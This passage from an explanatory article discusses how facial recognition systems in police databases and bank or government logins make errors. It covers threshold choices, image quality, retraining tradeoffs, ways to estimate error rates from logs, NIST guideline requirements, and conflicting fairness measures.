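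This is a large improvement, but 0.5% is still 50 times the limit in the NIST guidelines. The improvement also doesn't show how much the police would gain from an update, because Cognitec submitted different algorithms to NIST. The company estimates that the 2024 submission falls between versions 5.5 and 5.9 in accuracy and bias.

Wilding and Boffey report that an earlier update to the police database, a new search algorithm introduced in 2021, returned seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests. But women still had more false positives than men, so an update can improve overall results without removing a difference between groups.

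Buyers don't always explain why they keep old software. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it in 2025 without giving an official reason. In Britain, funding was probably one obstacle to updates. From 2016, the government limited investment in the Police National Database largely to keeping it running, because it planned to merge the database with another police system.

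An update also costs more than the licence fee. Templates from different versions are often incompatible, so the police might have to process about 19 million custody photographs again. They would then need to choose a new threshold and repeat the accuracy tests. Biometric Update suggests that vendors or regulators could require contracts that limit how long a buyer may use a version. Such a limit would help only if the buyer also retested the system, because a new version can make more errors than the old one if the threshold stays the same.

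The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm and expected the new one to enter service in 2026. In November 2026, inspectors still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Quality checks and advice to the user

Software can reject a poor image before it causes an error. The College of Policing describes a police tool, Face Reveal, that shows officers whether an image is good enough to search. If it isn't, they use traditional methods of identification. This avoids some bad searches, but the investigator gets no result from the software.

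A customer at home can try again, so the app should tell her what to change, such as "Turn away from the window", rather than just "try again". Most of the liveness systems that Howard and colleagues tested wrongly flagged fewer genuine users in office light than in near darkness, but the researchers did not test whether a prompt would persuade people to turn on a lamp. A developer could test a prompt by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how many in each half complete the login, how long they take and how many give up.

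Reference photographs need quality checks too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for face recognition. Police Scotland searched the Police National Database with 3,813 images in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. If the 2% match rate applies to those searches, about 76 produced a match. Poor photographs may not explain all the searches without a match, because some suspects have never been in custody. But police can retake a blurred photograph in seconds while the person is still at the station, and usually can't do so later.

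### Local thresholds and similar impostors

A threshold that works on the supplier's test images may not work on an operator's images, and some face matchers in the DHS Demonstration had a far higher false match rate (FMR) than their target. An operator can correct the threshold by measuring scores from its own users and cameras, but under the rule of 30 it needs about 300,000 independent comparisons to check an FMR of one in 10,000.

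Testing with similar impostors can show that a system's threshold is too low. In the DHS Rally, such impostors raised the median system's false match rate (FMR) about elevenfold. Testing doesn't reduce errors by itself, and raising the threshold would increase the false non-match rate (FNMR), so the operator has to measure by how much.

Local control can also make a system less strict. The National Physical Laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64 for live police cameras, but some police systems use 0.6, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Police can lower the threshold without a judge's approval. An operator that adjusts the threshold should therefore record who changed it, why, and how the change affected both error rates.

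### Retraining and replacing components

The clearest before-and-after result in the trials of complete systems came from replacing the face detector. A neural network found every face in the kiosk pictures, including those that OpenCV's older detector had missed. The neural network may need more computing power, but the developer doesn't have to retrain the face matcher.

Retraining has a less predictable effect. One classifier that Zhao and colleagues tested rejected random templates after retraining without making more ordinary errors, but adversarial training made a matcher perform worse on unaltered photographs. Companies whose gender classifiers did badly in public audits later released better versions, but the audits could not show which changes had helped.

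A repair can also cause more errors than it removes. In the earlier invented example of a million logins, backlight affected 2% of customers and caused 4,000 refusals, while the other customers had 9,800. Suppose retraining halves the FNMR in backlight from 20% to 10% but raises it elsewhere from 1% to 1.3%. Refusals would fall to 2,000 among backlit customers but rise to 12,740 among the others, increasing the total from 13,800 to 14,740. A developer who tested only backlit pictures would see the improvement but miss the overall increase.

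To avoid this, the developer should keep some of the failures out of the training data and test the new version on them and on a representative sample of ordinary logins. As with public benchmarks, no person should appear in both the training and the test pictures.

### A second factor and a fallback

The NIST guidelines allow a biometric login only in combination with something the user has, such as a registered phone. A stranger whose face matches would still need the phone. The protection is weaker against a customer's sister, who may look like her and live in the same house. Each additional factor also gives customers another way to lose access, such as breaking or losing their phone.

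At Login.gov, the General Services Administration (GSA) decided to add a second verification layer to the face-matching stage after suspicious accounts passed the identity check. Its anti-fraud team concluded that relying on a single method left the system exposed, Biometric Update reports. The effect of a second layer depends on how the operator combines it with the first. If two checks each refuse 10% of genuine users independently and users must pass both, 19% of genuine users fail. If passing either check is enough, 1% fail, but an attacker needs to defeat only the weaker check.

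A fallback can greatly reduce the harm from a refusal, as it did for people without biometric cards in Andhra Pradesh, though it doesn't make the matcher more accurate. The fallback needs enough staff to avoid waits like those ID.me's users faced. It also needs its own security tests, because better voice recognition cannot stop a caller who gets in by answering security questions.

### What developers need to know

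To choose among these repairs, a developer needs pictures or templates from failed logins, labeled to show which refusals were mistakes. It also needs a record of the conditions for each failure, such as the phone model, the light and the age of the reference photograph. The operator's settings matter just as much, because a rise in refusals may come from a stricter threshold or liveness check rather than the software.

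Login.gov's contract requirements show how an operator can obtain some of this information. Document-checking services must give reasons for each success or failure, and suppliers must report success rates, planned software changes and the sources of their training data. Login.gov also keeps control of users' data and restricts how suppliers may store and reuse it. This protects users' privacy but may prevent a developer from seeing the pictures its software got wrong.

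The operator could instead run the developer's diagnostic software on its own computers and send back only totals, such as the number of refusals by phone model and light level. These totals would be enough to find many common problems, but not to retrain a model on the failed pictures. They also wouldn't show which of the refused people were genuine, so the developer would have no labels.

### Estimating errors without knowing who logged in

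An operator can narrow down its FNMR without identifying each user. Let R be the share of comparisons that end in a non-match, q the share made by impostors and a the share of impostors' comparisons that match. Non-matches come from genuine users and from unsuccessful impostors, so

R = (1 − q) × FNMR + q × (1 − a).

A bank can read R from its log but doesn't know q or a. If it can assume that impostors make at most a share Q of the attempts, and Q is smaller than R, the FNMR must lie between

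(R − Q) / (1 − Q) and R / (1 − Q).

The FNMR is at its lower limit if impostors make the full share Q of attempts and all fail, and at its upper limit if they all succeed. For example, if 2.5% of comparisons are non-matches and impostors make at most 0.5% of attempts, the FNMR is between 2.0% and 2.5%. If impostors could make 2% of attempts, the range widens to 0.5% to 2.6%.

The method can also reveal a fault that affects one group of users. Suppose 2% of comparisons fail on one phone model and 6% on another, and impostors make at most 0.5% of the attempts on each. The FNMR is then at most about 2.0% on the first and at least 5.5% on the second, so the bank can start investigating the second phone model without first identifying who made each attempt.

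The formula's result depends on the limit Q. The bank could estimate Q by checking a random sample of logins another way, such as through a branch visit, but this would miss impostors who also deceive that check. The limit can also suddenly stop holding if a criminal group makes thousands of automated attempts. Random variation adds uncertainty when there are few logins. The formula also leaves out people whose pictures never reached the matcher.

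The bank can't estimate the FMR from the log in this way, because the log doesn't show which matches were false. If the bank stores templates centrally, it can compare different customers with each other instead. It could divide 600,000 customers into 300,000 pairs and compare a login template from one person in each pair with the other's reference, so that no two comparisons share a person. At an FMR of one in 10,000, about 30 pairs would match, which is just enough for the rule of 30.

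This test assumes that different accounts belong to different people. Someone with two accounts would produce a correct match that looks like an error, so a reviewer should examine the matching pairs. Random pairing would also understate the risk from impostors who resemble the customer. The bank could reduce this bias by pairing customers of the same sex and similar age. It would need a lawful basis for these comparisons and could not make them if the templates never leave customers' phones. Neither estimate measures how well the system resists masks or injected video.

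### What the NIST guidelines require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, officially numbered SP 800-63-4, meet some of these needs:

| What developers need | What the guidelines ask operators to do | What developers may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled failures | Offer a fallback and a way to complain | Labels that show which refusals were mistakes |
| Capture conditions | Test in conditions similar to real use, including users' devices | The light, pose and device in each failed login |
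| Operator's settings | Keep the FMR at or below one in 10,000 for every group, and limit failed attempts | The threshold and quality settings in use |
| Error estimates from real use | Evaluate the service continuously; tracking pass, failure and abandonment rates is recommended | A way to turn these rates into an FMR and FNMR |

The guidelines set a fixed limit on false matches but, for logins, only recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. Login.gov asks its face-matching suppliers for 1% or lower, according to Biometric Update. Since neither figure covers refusals outside the face comparison, an operator should also set a limit on refusals across the whole transaction.

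The requirement to test in realistic conditions is more useful to developers than another benchmark score. But testing before launch can't cover every new phone or change in the users. If the failure rate rises after launch, the cause may be more bad pictures or more fraud, and the guidelines leave operators to work out which.

### When fairness measures disagree

Developers also need to know which measure of fairness a buyer will use, because a change that improves one can worsen another. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the police algorithm show how. The table treats three thresholds as three systems. The last column gives the largest difference in missed matches between any two of the six groups defined by sex and ethnicity:

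| Threshold | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White women | Ratio | Difference | Largest gap in missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 4.8 | 56.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.8 | 9.9% | 0.1% | About 99 | 9.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Undefined | 0.0 points | 16.0 points |

A threshold of 0.7 looks far fairer than 0.8 by the ratio but worse by the difference. A buyer who relied on the ratio would choose a system that returns a wrong candidate in 72% of non-mated searches for Black women. At 0.9, the two groups have no false positives, but the gap in missed matches is larger than at 0.7 or 0.8, with 17% missed for Black men and 1% for Asian men.

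Ratios are also unstable when one of the rates is very low, as it is for White women at a threshold of 0.8. CaraComp cites a leading algorithm whose false positive rate is 358 times as high for older West African women as for middle-aged Eastern European men. Without the two rates, a reader can't tell whether the women's rate is high or the men's is extremely low.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much fairness measures conflict and reports high values for two public face matchers. The experiment is weak evidence because it divided people by the first letter of their names instead of by demographic group. In the paper's example results, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. If the formula ranks accuracy from low to high, as it does the error rates, the index is about 0.9 even though the measures agree.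 Converting accuracy into an error rate first reduces the index to about 0.02. The reported conflict may therefore come largely from mixing measures where high is good with measures where high is bad.

No index can resolve the conflict in the police results, because false positives and missed matches harm different people. A buyer can avoid arguing over ratios by setting a maximum for each error rate that the system must meet for every group. The NIST guidelines do this for false matches but not for false non-matches, so a login system could meet their false match limit for every group and still wrongly reject people in one group far more often than in another.
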